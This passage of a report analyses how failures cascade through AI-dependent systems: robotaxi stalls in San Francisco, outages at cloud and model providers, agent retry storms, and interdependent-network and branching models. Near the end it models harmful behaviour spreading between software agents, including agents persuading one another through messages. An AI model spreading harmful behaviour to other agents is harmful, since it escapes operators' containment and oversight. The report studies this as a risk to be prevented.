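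Robotaxis were only one cause of the jam. More people than expected had driven to the event, and Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things". Human drivers were stuck too. Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, told city officials that 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less at 9 p.m., and it blamed Waymo for obstructing key roads.

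Still, an account by the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, suggests the cars made matters worse. In a letter quoted in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026), he wrote that they had struggled with growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians, then stopped in traffic lanes and blocked key streets. According to ABC7 San Francisco, he also cited reports that the manual overrides, which should let emergency crews move a car themselves, had not worked as designed. If those reports are correct, the overrides were another fallback that failed.

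Waymo confirmed that some of the cars then ran out of battery but did not say how many. A flat battery prolongs the delay because remote staff can no longer move the car, and the tow truck it needs has to get through the same traffic. This is an escalating failure in the sense used earlier, and it would be worse if many cars had started the evening with similar charge.

The evidence does not show whether requests for remote help overwhelmed Waymo's staff again. The cars may instead have been unable to move through the crowd. The event therefore doesn't prove that the December changes failed, but it suggests that preparing for one kind of disruption gives limited protection against another. An alert for any unusual rise in stopped cars would cover more cases than an alert for dark traffic signals.

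### Rules for the whole fleet

San Francisco has asked California's regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet, and to have companies test those plans with local agencies. The city also wants data on where cars stop and for how long, which Waymo normally treats as confidential. The link to fleet size is the most useful part of the request, because a plan that works for 300 cars may fail badly for 800. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that the December outage raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's current rule-making needed to address.

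The commission has been slow to address emergency planning. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, covers exemptions, permits, airports and specially built vehicles, but not emergency planning, although the proceeding remains open. In July, a member of Congress proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

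China has gone further in addressing self-driving cars' dependence on outside systems. A final draft of its national safety standard, completed in June, requires a self-driving system to rely on its onboard software when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. The industry ministry announced the standard in August, and it takes effect next July, according to *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). How much the standard helps will depend on how regulators interpret the draft's call for a "reasonable" response. The cars in Wuhan apparently used their onboard software to stop in the road, and if regulators judge each car separately and accept that response, the rule would allow a fleet to stop together again.

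## Outages of cloud and AI services on which many agents depend

A robotaxi that loses its network connection can still sense its surroundings and steer, but a software agent that loses its hosted model usually cannot act. Providers' accounts of their own outages explain well why these services fail, but contain much less about what customers' agents did during the outages. The software at fault also nearly always followed fixed rules, so these accounts are better evidence about supporting systems than about learned controllers.

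### The layers under an agent

Suppose an agent is checking a company's invoices against its orders. At each step it sends a request to a hosted model, receives an instruction, such as to open the next invoice, carries it out with ordinary software and sends back the result. The request often passes through a delivery network, such as Cloudflare's, which sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes the system that serves such requests at Microsoft. A gateway receives the request, a load balancer picks machines with room for it, and an inference engine on those machines runs the model. The machines belong to a cloud region, which needs electricity, cooling and network links.

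A failure in any of these layers can stop the agent, and each layer has few suppliers. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that over 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers. A single cloud region or delivery network may serve more than one of those providers.

Agents are more exposed to outages than people who ask a chatbot a question, because agents' tasks last longer. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, Anthropic reported 99.4% uptime for its Claude website over 90 days, which is about 13 hours of downtime. If the downtime came as 13 one-hour outages, an outage would affect a single question 0.6% of the time and a four-hour task about 3% of the time.

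### What an agent does when a call fails

When the hosted model fails, the agent can't reason about the problem, because the reasoning happens in the model. The program around the model has to decide what to do, and people usually write its rules in advance. It has four main options:

- It can wait. This is safe if the task can stand still. An agent checking invoices can resume in the afternoon, but one that has shut down an old payment system and not yet started the new one would leave the company unable to pay anyone.
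- It can retry, which suits brief faults. Retrying is risky for actions that should happen only once. If a bank's reply to a payment order gets lost, the agent may pay the same invoice again.
- It can switch to another provider.
- It can continue with partial information. This mostly happens when a tool fails and the model still works. A purchasing agent that can't reach the stock database might order from last week's figures. The model makes this choice, so learned behaviour matters here, and in the trials described earlier agents overlooked many faults that did not produce an error message.

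An agent needs accurate error messages to choose correctly between waiting and switching provider. On 2 June 2026 a configuration change at OpenAI disabled a service that helps limit how many requests each customer sends. OpenAI's coding agent Codex then received "too many requests" errors when the customer had not sent too many (OpenAI, 2026). The usual response to that error is to slow down, so a program designed to switch provider during an outage might have waited instead.

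Some faults produce no error message. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to its Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, according to InfoQ (2025), and users complained of poorer answers. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, found a similar problem in a gateway, software that passes requests to several model providers. If two requests in one conversation arrived together, one could erase the other's part of the history, and the gateway still reported success. A fallback triggered by errors would not have started in either case.

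### How one fault reaches so many customers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers worldwide. According to the company, the update made the software look for a 21st input value when only 20 existed, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand because a computer that crashes on starting up can't download a correction. Sending the update to 1% of machines first would probably have limited the crashes to about 85,000 machines.

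Amazon's outage of 19–20 October 2025 began in the directory that programs in its northern Virginia region use to find DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services rely on. Amazon runs several copies of the program that updates this directory, so that updates can continue if one fails. According to Amazon's post-mortem, a slow copy wrote an outdated entry over a new one, and another copy then deleted the outdated entry as part of routine cleanup. This left the directory with no address for DynamoDB, and engineers had to restore it by hand. Running several copies made this fault possible, since it arose from two of them working on the same entry.

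Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 involved a system closer to a learned controller. The company uses a machine-learning model to tell automated visitors from people. A change to database permissions filled the file listing the model's input features with duplicates, which pushed it over a size limit in the software that handles customers' traffic. That software crashed across the network, and many services, including ChatGPT, became unreachable. The model itself had not malfunctioned. Some customers were on an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites set to block likely bots also blocked people. The zero had the same effect as the placeholder temperature of zero in the earlier cooling example.

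OpenAI's outages in 2026 had similar triggers:

| Date | What set off the outage | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | A routine deployment removed a setting needed to route requests | Successful ChatGPT requests fell by about 35% at the worst point |
| 4 March | A scheduler carried out a large batch of queued actions at once | Less model capacity for about 30 minutes |
| 23 July | A supplier's maintenance system removed network routes from too many devices | Errors over almost seven hours |
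| 25 July | An incompatible configuration update broke a service that handles logins | Two outages in one night |

The details come from OpenAI's accounts of 12 February, 4 March, 23 July and 25 July. A protective mechanism made the supplier's fault on 23 July worse, much as happened in the data-centre disconnections. Service had begun to recover when the supplier's automatic defences against flood attacks activated in additional regions and dropped OpenAI's traffic, causing a second wave of errors. Monitoring can also cause failures, as it did in December 2024, when a new service for collecting performance data made thousands of OpenAI's machines perform resource-intensive operations at the same time. This overwhelmed the systems controlling them, according to the post-mortem quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*.

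Each of these outages began with a change or an automated action, rather than with worn-out hardware or a surge in customers. Companies choose which outages to explain in public, so these cases are not a fair sample. They still suggest that spare machines are a weak defence against the largest outages, because a change that reaches every machine also reaches the spares.

Releasing changes in stages is a better defence, but a staged security patch leaves some machines vulnerable for longer. This trade-off became harder in 2026 as AI models found thousands of software vulnerabilities within a few months. In November, outages hit Microsoft's email service, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and the internal network of the National Security Agency within a week. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said officials had ruled out cyberattacks and believed the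 outages occurred because companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*).

The published details only partly support Clayton's view. Microsoft blamed two bugs, one a day old and the other unnoticed for three months, and the aviation agency traced its outage to a router. Neither explanation mentions a hurried patch, although one could have caused either fault. The risk he described is still real, since many organisations may install the same patch in the same week and suffer from the same mistake in it.

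### What incident records show

Ranganathan and colleagues used internal records to classify 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's model-serving system from April to June 2025. About 60% arose in the inference engine, often as timeouts, and about 20% in the infrastructure underneath. Monitoring software detected about 74% of the incidents. About 96% affected only one endpoint, an address at which customers reach a model, which is good evidence that Microsoft usually contains its failures.

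The remaining 4%, about six incidents in three months, spread further. The sample probably also understates the danger of very large outages. Microsoft rates incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4, and all 156 were rated 2 or 2.5. The figures omit any incident rated 0 or 1 in those months, which would be the most likely to stop many customers at once.

Microsoft's AI services have also been harder to monitor than its other cloud services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in the two groups from June 2020 to February 2024. People rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others, and engineers took about 70% longer to bring the AI incidents under control. Among the serious incidents, 14.5% involved invalid output, which users often noticed first.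 Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the comparison may favor the older services.

Chu, Talluri and colleagues compared eight public services from three providers for the ICPE 2025 conference. They found that failures at OpenAI and Anthropic followed weekly patterns, and that OpenAI's services were better isolated from one another's failures than Anthropic's. Services that tend to fail in the same busy hours will have overlapping outages more often than one would predict from their uptime figures, so the weekly patterns matter when judging whether an overlap is a coincidence.

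### 3 September 2026

Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok, three of the most widely used AI services, failed during overlapping periods on the morning of 3 September 2026.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:23 a.m. | Errors begin in several Claude models |
| 6:30 a.m. | Grok's outage begins |
| 7:43 a.m. | A routing error cuts off some users of ChatGPT and Codex |
| 8:17 a.m. | OpenAI applies a fix |
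| 9:16 a.m. | Claude's outage ends |
| 9:55 a.m. | OpenAI declares its incident resolved |
| 10:05 a.m. | SpaceXAI reports that Grok is fixed |

The starting times for Claude and Grok come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and most of the rest from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). The time OpenAI's outage ended comes from Info-Tech Research Group. The last entry is from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, which puts the end of OpenAI's outage earlier, at 9:15. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm an outage. After the fix, OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex from a phone might have to pair the device again.

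SpaceXAI said its compute centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had an outage, and apologised to its "compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure issue. In the first reports, none of the companies had confirmed a common cause.

Shared hosting is the most plausible link between the Grok and Claude outages. ITPro had reported in May that Anthropic was renting all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, and the two services began to fail seven minutes apart. This evidence is circumstantial, and Anthropic also uses machines from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic does rent all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines, so a common fault would have to be in something both sets of machines share, such as a power supply or a network link.

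Memphis does not obviously explain the failure of ChatGPT, which began more than an hour later. Some people suggested that users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, but OpenAI blamed a routing error. Both explanations could be true, since a routing change at OpenAI in another incident sent too much traffic to a small share of its machines and overloaded them for about 40 minutes. OpenAI could test the idea by publishing its request counts. A sharp rise in traffic before 7:43 would mean that users moving from rivals probably contributed, while the absence of one would show that they didn't start the problem.

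Coincidence is hard to rule out as an explanation for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok being down at the same time. Notebookcheck gives 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT, or about eight hours of downtime in 90 days, and 13 hours for Claude. Suppose Grok had 11 hours, every outage lasts an hour, and the three services fail independently. All three would then be down together about once in 335 years. If outages happen only in the busiest quarter of the week, this would happen about once in 21 years. A reporter would have been just as interested in any other three of the five best-known services. There are ten such combinations, so on that assumption some three of the five would be down together about once every two years.

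These rough figures broadly match the record, though real outages vary in length. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) described ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all failing on one morning in June 2024.

If a fault in Memphis caused both the Grok and Claude outages, only the ChatGPT outage has to be a coincidence. On the same assumptions, the chance of an OpenAI outage starting while the other two were down was about 1.4%, or 5.5% if outages cluster in busy hours. The most likely explanation therefore seems to be a shared fault in Memphis and a separate one at OpenAI. Info-Tech Research Group was more cautious, describing the events only as overlapping outages that post-incident reports might later connect.

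### Keeping a second provider ready

The usual advice is to keep a second provider ready. After the September outages, Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, recommended using several models and having fallback procedures, ITPro reported. Claude was failing for almost three hours, but a customer who could switch between Claude and ChatGPT would have been without both for only about 34 minutes, or somewhat longer if OpenAI's later errors affected that customer. With Grok as the backup, switching would have shortened the interruption by only a few minutes.

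Switching to a second provider protects well against a fault inside one provider, which is the most common kind in Microsoft's records. It protects much less if both providers use the same data centre or delivery network, and not at all if the customer's own internet connection fails. Even a working backup may handle the task differently, because the second model may misinterpret instructions tuned for the first. The developer has to test the whole task on both models, and again whenever either changes. The two models may also share some of the errors measured earlier.

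Switching providers during an outage becomes less effective as more customers do it. Suppose three providers each carry 100 units of traffic and have room for 130. If one fails and half of its customers switch, the other two carry 125 each, which is within their capacity. If all of its customers switch, the other two have to carry 150 each, and the overload may cause new failures. If two providers fail together and half of their customers switch, the remaining provider has to carry 200.

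During another provider's outage, a provider that is nearly full could refuse new traffic. This would keep its service running for existing customers but leave those who had planned to switch to it without a backup. A customer who needs a dependable backup would have to pay a second provider to reserve capacity. That is expensive, but probably worthwhile for an agent that can't safely stop partway through a task.

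### How retries prolong an outage

Retries can overload a provider even if no customers switch providers. Suppose the program that runs an agent makes up to four attempts at each request, and the gateway between that program and the provider makes up to four attempts at each of those. During a complete outage, one request becomes 16.

Agents that retry at the same time can make an outage worse. Pandey and Singh were running 100 agents in parallel when the model provider had a momentary fault. All the agents retried at the same fixed interval, so they hit the provider's limit together each time. A quarter of the requests failed permanently, although the original fault had passed almost at once. This could happen if, for example, the provider accepted 25 requests in each round and every agent gave up after three rounds. This was a small test by two engineers on one system, but the mechanism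 has been known in computing for decades. The fixed retry rule was enough to synchronise the agents, without any learned behaviour.

Retries have also added to the load in full-scale outages. OpenAI found that retries temporarily increased traffic during the 12 February outage, although the service still recovered within 20 minutes. Repeated connections from one of OpenAI's internal services caused the 2 June outage by using up capacity that several products shared.

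The worst case of this kind was at Amazon in October 2025. Amazon restored its database directory within about three hours, but the system that manages its physical servers then had to renew contact with a very large number of them. The attempts took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had to restrict new work and restart parts of the system before it could catch up, and customers had trouble starting new virtual machines until the following afternoon. This is good evidence that a joint response can damage the supporting system, though the response came from Amazon's own fixed-rule software, not from customers' agents.

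The standard remedy, which is easy to implement, is for each program to wait longer after every failed attempt and add a random delay, so that programs that failed at the same time don't all retry at once. If Pandey and Singh's 100 agents had spread their next attempts at random over a minute, an average of fewer than two attempts would have arrived each second. Longer waits alone would not have spread out the attempts, because agents that all wait one second, then two, then four still retry at the same time.

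Random delays spread requests out but do not reduce their number. If the surviving providers lack the capacity for all of them, some agents have to stop sending requests, preferably those with the least urgent work first. A provider can't easily arrange this, because a request from an agent that sorts holiday photographs may look about the same as one from an agent that schedules ambulance repairs. Customers would have to label the urgency of their requests honestly, and they have little reason to do so unless urgent requests cost more.

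## Models of how failure spreads between dependent systems

The queue that held up Waymo's cars and the retries that prolonged cloud outages both follow simple rules, so a short calculation can reproduce them. The calculation is harder when a failure passes from one system to another and back. Engineers have modeled this for more than twenty years, mostly for power grids and the communication networks that help run them. Almost everything in this section is theoretical, and few of the models include anything like a learned controller. The best real data concern power lines, whose protection follows fixed rules.

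*Review on modeling and simulation of interdependent critical infrastructure systems* (Ouyang, 2014) sorts the models into six families. Empirical studies look for patterns in records of past failures. Agent-based simulations give each component its own rules. System-dynamics models track the flows and feedbacks of a whole sector. Economic models treat each infrastructure as an industry that buys from the others, and network models represent each one as points joined by links. The sixth family contains the remaining methods.

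The empirical studies are a useful check on the models. Ouyang describes a database of 1,749 infrastructure failures in 29 European countries, in which cascades reached only a few kinds of infrastructure and stopped after a few steps. Only two cases involved mutually dependent systems. Perhaps operators manage these links well, or the links are weak, or news reports miss the more technical failures. Still, anyone who uses a model in which small faults regularly bring down everything has to explain why the recorded cascades were so limited.

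### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) presents the best-known network model. The 2003 Italian blackout was one motive for it. The model links a network of power stations to a network of computers. Each station is controlled by one particular computer and supplies that computer's electricity. The inputs are the pattern of links inside each network and the share of nodes (stations or computers) that fail at the start. A node keeps working only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network.

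The failure then goes back and forth:

1. Some stations fail at random, and their computers fail with them.
2. This cuts other stations off from the main cluster of stations. They fail too, along with their computers.
3. The loss of those computers cuts further computers off from the main cluster of computers. They fail and take their stations with them.
4. The process repeats until a round removes nothing.

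The output is the share S of nodes still working at the end. If the links are random, each node has k of them on average, and a share p of nodes survives the initial failure, then

one network: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

two networks: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the surviving cluster. With two networks, a node and its partner both need such a link, so the chance is squared. The table gives the solutions for k = 4.

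| Nodes left after the initial failure | Still working at the end, one network | Still working at the end, two networks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | none |
| 30% | 9% | none |

Part of a single network stays connected as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial failure, where k is the average number of links per node. With k = 4, that is 25%. Two dependent networks need about 2.4554/k, or 61%. Just above that limit, about 1.2564/k of the nodes (31%) still work, and just below it none do.

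The equations show why the collapse is abrupt. When S is small, the right-hand side for one network is close to pkS. Because this is proportional to S, a surviving cluster can be of any size, and the cluster shrinks gradually as p falls. For two networks the right-hand side is close to pk²S², which is much less than S when S is small. A small cluster therefore can't survive, because each round leaves fewer nodes than the one before. Only a large cluster can last, and below the limit no cluster is large enough.

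Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a collapse just below the limit takes many rounds. If each round took a few minutes, operators might see a slow decline for some time before it sped up. In a small network the limit is not sharp, because nodes fail at random.

Adding networks makes the system more fragile. Ouyang's review gives an equation for any number of networks, with that number replacing the exponent 2. For three networks, the limit is about 3.09/k, so with k = 4, 77% of the system's nodes must survive the initial failure for the system to keep working.

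The model leaves out batteries, repairs and the amount of power or data that each link carries. Its least realistic assumption for AI controllers is that each one must belong to the largest cluster to keep working. A robotaxi needs a connection to its remote staff but not to other robotaxis. If only the power stations have to stay connected to one another, the equation reduces to the one for a single network, and the collapse becomes gradual again. The abrupt collapse is therefore a good reason to worry about two grids or two communication networks that depend on each other, but a weaker reason to worry about a fleet.

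### Losses that pass from sector to sector

Haimes and Jiang took a different approach in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, which adapts the economist Wassily Leontief's tables of what industries buy from one another. Their inoperability model describes each system by a single number, the share of its function that it has lost. In matrix form it is

x = Ax + c

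where c lists the initial losses, x lists the final losses, and each entry in the table A gives the share of one system's loss that passes to another.

Suppose, with invented coefficients, that a cloud service loses half as much of its function as the power supply does. Controllers lose 0.8 of the cloud's loss plus 0.2 of the power supply's. The power supply in turn loses 0.1 of whatever the controllers lose, because some of them help to run the grid. If a storm takes out 10% of the power supply, then

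power = 0.10 + 0.1 × controllers

cloud = 0.5 × power

controllers = 0.8 × cloud + 0.2 × power

The initial 10% loss of power causes a 5% loss in the cloud and a 6% loss in the controllers (4% through the cloud and 2% directly). The controllers' loss then reduces power by another 0.6%, and the next pass around the loop adds 6% of that 0.6%. The total losses settle at about 10.6% for power, 5.3% for the cloud and 6.4% for the controllers.

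Most of this damage passes from power to the systems that need it. The feedback adds only 0.6 percentage points because the link from controllers to power is weak. If the coefficient for that link were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the power supply would lose 14.3%. This coefficient corresponds to the last of the four claims in the background, that the controllers' response damages the supporting system, and is probably the hardest to measure.

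The method's main advantage is that the data are easy to get, since governments publish tables of trade between industries. Cimellaro, Crupi and colleagues applied it to the New York area after the storm of October 2012 in *Modeling Interdependencies of Critical Infrastructures After Hurricane Sandy*. *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) extends the method to include change over time and infrastructures that can be in several states of partial failure.

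But trade between industries is a poor measure of dependence in an emergency. A phone company may pay nothing for satellite timing signals and still need them. Ouyang warns that the coefficients describe normal operation, so the model approximates small disturbances well but not large ones. In the example, a complete loss of power would give a final loss of 106%, which is impossible.

The linear model also does not allow for substitution, whereas some related economic models let firms switch to other inputs when one runs short. Ouyang cites an estimate that an attack on the Los Angeles power system would cost $20.5 billion if firms did not adapt, but $2.8 billion if they saved power, generated their own and rescheduled production. An AI controller's fallback serves the same purpose as these measures, so a model that omits fallbacks could overstate the harm several times over.

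### Counting failures by generation

Branching models ignore which component fails and count only how many do. The input is m, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One initial failure leads to m failures in the next generation, m² in the one after, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

The total is 2 if m is 0.5, 10 if m is 0.9 and 100 if m is 0.99. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade may grow until no components are left to fail. The feedback in the inoperability example is a sum of the same form, with 0.06 in place of m.

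Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, measured m, the average number of further outages each outage led to, from 14 years of a large North American utility's records. They treated line outages less than an hour apart as one cascade and started a new generation after any gap of more than a minute. The 10,942 automatic outages formed 6,687 cascades, of which 84% ended with the first generation. They found that m was 0.28, so the expected total was about 1.4 outages per initial outage. The share of cascades with more than five outages rose from 0.2% in the first generation to 2.7% by the end.

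The value of m was much higher in cascades that involved bad weather (0.55) than in the others (0.13), which gives expected totals of about 2.2 and 1.15. However, the method relies on timing alone, so if a storm brings down five separate lines in forty minutes, it counts them as a cascade even though no line affected another. Dobson and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The figure of 0.55 therefore probably mixes cascading failures with common-cause ones.

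Many cascades also began with a common cause. Two lines went out at almost the same time in 8.4% of initial events, but independent failures could explain at most 0.2%. Over half of these pairs met at one end. A likely reason is that the protection at some substations disconnects two lines for a single fault.

The data-centre disconnections of July 2026 raise the same difficulty. A loss of 1,099 MW came 67 seconds after a loss of 2,970 MW, just long enough to count as a new generation under Dobson and colleagues' rule. By that rule, each megawatt lost in the first generation led to the loss of 0.37 MW in the second. But if repeated voltage dips caused both losses, the true figure is zero because the first loss did not cause the second.

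A branching model is easy to extend to several kinds of component. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) replaces m with a table that lists, for each kind of failure, how many failures of every kind it causes on average. Suppose each failed phone mast stops 20 robotaxis, and each stopped robotaxi causes an average of 0.02 further mast failures by delaying repair crews. One failed mast then leads to 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 more, and the expected totals are about 1.7 masts and 33 cars. If the fleet triples, so that each mast stops 60 cars, each failed mast leads to 1.2 more and the outage can keep growing. A model of the cars alone would not show this growth, because no car directly stops another.

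The same paper notes that a branching model does not directly represent the physics of a cascade. This matters because m can change as a system nears capacity. Suppose ten parallel power lines each carry 80 MW and can carry up to 100. If one fails, the other nine carry 89 MW each, and if two fail, the remaining eight carry exactly 100. A third failure pushes the last seven to 114 MW, and all of them fail. An estimate of m from years of single and double failures on these lines would have been zero.

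Load redistribution models calculate such flows directly from the layout of the grid and each line's flow and limit. When a line fails, the model calculates where its power goes, removes any overloaded line and repeats the process. These models need much more data than a branching model does, and Ouyang notes that companies often keep the details confidential.

### A rule for each agent

In an agent-based simulation, the modeller writes a rule for each participant and runs the system to see what happens. The inputs are the agents, their rules and a disturbance, and the output is a simulated history. This is the most suitable family for AI controllers, because each controller can have its own trip threshold, battery and fallback. ("Agent" here means any component with its own rule, not only a program that uses a language model.)

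US national laboratories have built such simulations since at least 2000. Ouyang describes one from Argonne that linked the markets for electricity and natural gas. It showed that operators should watch emergency gas purchases by power stations, because these could spread an electrical failure to the gas system. The power stations could cause this just by responding sensibly to a shortage, without any component breaking.

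A simple model shows how retries can keep a failure going after its cause has gone, which computer scientists call a metastable failure. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a minute and normally receives 80. A program that waits too long for a reply sends its request once more, and the server does as much work on the duplicate as on the original. If a short fault creates a long enough queue, every program waits too long and the load rises to 160 requests a minute. The queue then keeps growing after the fault is over. If the server had normally received only 40 requests a minute, duplicates would have raised the load to 80, and the queue would have cleared.

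*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) builds a similar model in which one agent is a server and the other is a program that resends each unanswered request every four time steps. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) treats the queue as a random process and examines which queue sizes, request rates and retry rules make such a failure possible. A company could check this before an outage.

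Synchronised retries can also keep a fallback system unavailable. In *ContinuityBench* (2026), 100 processes switched at once from a failed model provider to Google's Gemini, and their synchronised retries kept Gemini unavailable.

The main weakness of agent-based models is that their results depend on the rules the modeller chose. Ouyang notes that these rules can be hard to justify and that data to calibrate them are scarce. If the modeller guesses how a learned controller behaves without its supporting system, instead of testing it, the simulated spread of failure will reflect that guess.

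### Does more coupling raise the risk?

In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, connecting two networks always makes them more fragile. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, object that the model leaves out the physics of power flow and the reason for connecting the networks.

One objection to models in which failure spreads from neighbour to neighbour is that real grid failures do not spread this way. When a line fails, its power moves to every parallel path, so the next line to fail may be far away. In the 1996 blackout in the western United States, many successive outages were hundreds of miles apart. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) partly addresses this by redrawing the network so that each link shows how likely one component's failure is to follow another's.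 Failures do spread locally in the redrawn network, but its layout differs from that of the physical grid.

Korkali and colleagues first compared a simple contagion model with a power-flow model on five network layouts, each with 2,383 nodes. Both models ranked the layouts in nearly the same order of robustness, so simple models are useful for some purposes. But in the power-flow model, the layout of the real Polish grid appeared much more vulnerable, and robustness declined more gradually as the initial failure grew.

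Korkali and colleagues then connected the Polish grid to a simulated communication network. Once a minute, a control centre read the state of every node it could reach and reduced supply or demand to relieve overloaded lines. Each simulation began with the random failure of 5% of the nodes, and the researchers measured how often the grid could still serve at least half of its original demand. They varied the share of grid nodes with a communication link, tried three rules for how failures cross between the networks, and ran Buldyrev and colleagues' model for comparison.

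| Model | How failures cross between the networks | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communication never fails, because its batteries always work | Lower risk |
| Intermediate | Communication at a node fails with a probability equal to the share of local demand lost | Lower risk |
| Vulnerable | A node's generators and demand also disconnect as soon as its communication fails | Higher risk |
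| Buldyrev and colleagues | A failure in either network immediately breaks links in the other | Higher risk |

Coupling reduced the risk in the ideal and intermediate versions, because the control centre could stop a cascade that the grid alone could not. In the vulnerable version coupling did harm, but it only slightly reduced the average share of demand served, according to the 2014 preprint of the study by Korkali and colleagues.

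Other models differ on how much coupling is best. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that an individual network does best with a moderate number of connections to its neighbours. A few connections let it pass on excess load, but with too many, it receives overloads from its neighbours more often than it sends them its own. Cascades across all the networks together also grew larger as connections increased. In Korkali and colleagues' models, however, the best level of coupling was always either none or the maximum.

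These results conflict less than they seem to, because the links in the models serve different purposes. A link adds a way to fail if the node can't work without it, but a link that only provides help is useful as long as the node can manage when the link breaks. Whether coupling raises the risk therefore depends largely on what a node can fall back on when a link fails.

This is less reassuring for AI controllers than for the grid. Korkali and colleagues call the vulnerable version unrealistic because grid engineers design substations to keep running on local equipment when they lose communication. Software agents that stop when their hosted model fails behave almost exactly as the vulnerable version assumes. The robotaxis in Wuhan did too, if the published explanation is right.

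The simulations also assume that the control centre always chooses the best action given the readings it has, even when it has lost contact with part of the grid. The study is therefore good evidence that a controller that works during an emergency reduces risk, but it provides no evidence that a learned controller would work in an emergency unlike anything in its training.

### What a model of AI controllers has to add

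The earlier inoperability example can be modified to show what happens when controllers have a threshold. The coefficients for power and cloud stay the same, but every controller runs the same software, which works normally until the cloud has lost 20% of its function and then stops. This version omits the controllers' direct need for power.

| Initial loss of power | Controllers lost, linear model | Controllers lost, shared threshold |
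|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4% | none |
| 35% | 22.3% | none |
| 45% | 28.7% | all |

The linear model overstates the harm from small and medium disturbances and greatly understates the harm from large ones. If the controllers had different thresholds, the number that fail would rise gradually with the size of the disturbance, as in the threshold model described earlier, instead of jumping from none to all.

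The threshold also makes recovery harder. Once all the controllers have stopped, the power supply loses another 10%. Suppose engineers then repair part of the storm damage, reducing the loss from the storm from 45% to 35%. The total loss is then 45%, so the cloud is still down by 22.5% and the controllers stay off, although they would have kept running if the storm had caused only a 35% loss from the start. The engineers have to bring the loss from the storm below 30% before the controllers can restart. If half of the controllers had a fallback that did not use the cloud, only the other half would stop, and they could restart once the loss from the storm fell below 35%.

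Some recent models cover parts of this problem. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by two Federal Reserve staff members in a personal capacity, presents the most ambitious one. It models a fleet of software agents that share one foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which developers build many applications. A fault in the shared model harms all the agents at once, much as in the beta-factor model. In the paper's example, the fault has a 3% chance of occurring and does one unit of harm to each agent, on top of 0.15 units of ordinary harm. The average harm per agent is 0.18 units, but in the worst 5% of cases it averages 0.75. Enlarging the fleet does not reduce the worst-case figure, though without the shared fault it would approach 0.15 as the fleet grew.

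Nagaraj and Lee also let harmful behaviour spread from agent to agent. If each affected agent passes it to b others on average, a large outbreak is possible only when b is above 1, and it reaches a share S of the fleet given by

S = 1 − e^(−bS)

For b = 2, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into 16 isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one place to 5% of the fleet, although a fault in the shared model would start in all 16 groups at once. The groups also have to be isolated along every route by which failure can spread. If b is 0.8 through shared tools and credentials, and agents can also persuade one another through messages with a b of 0.4, the total is 1.2. An operator who checked only the tools and credentials would wrongly conclude that a large outbreak was impossible.

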